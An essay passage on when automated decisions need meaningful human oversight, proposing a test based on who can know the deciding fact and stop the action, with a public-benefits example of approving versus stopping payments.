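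Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen when meaningful oversight is impossible. In a workable test, the organisation would first identify the fact that decides whether the action is right, such as whether this person is surrendering or whether this child attended the day-care centre. It would then establish who can know that fact at the time and whether that person can stop the action. If nobody can do both, and nobody can delay the action until someone can, the organisation should not hand the action to a machine.

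How much context a decision needs can vary within a single office. Software that approves a benefit on its own needs little, because a mistake costs public money and the office can check later. If the same software stops a benefit on its own, the family may be unable to pay rent by the time anyone asks them a question. A legislator could let software approve benefits on its own but not stop them.
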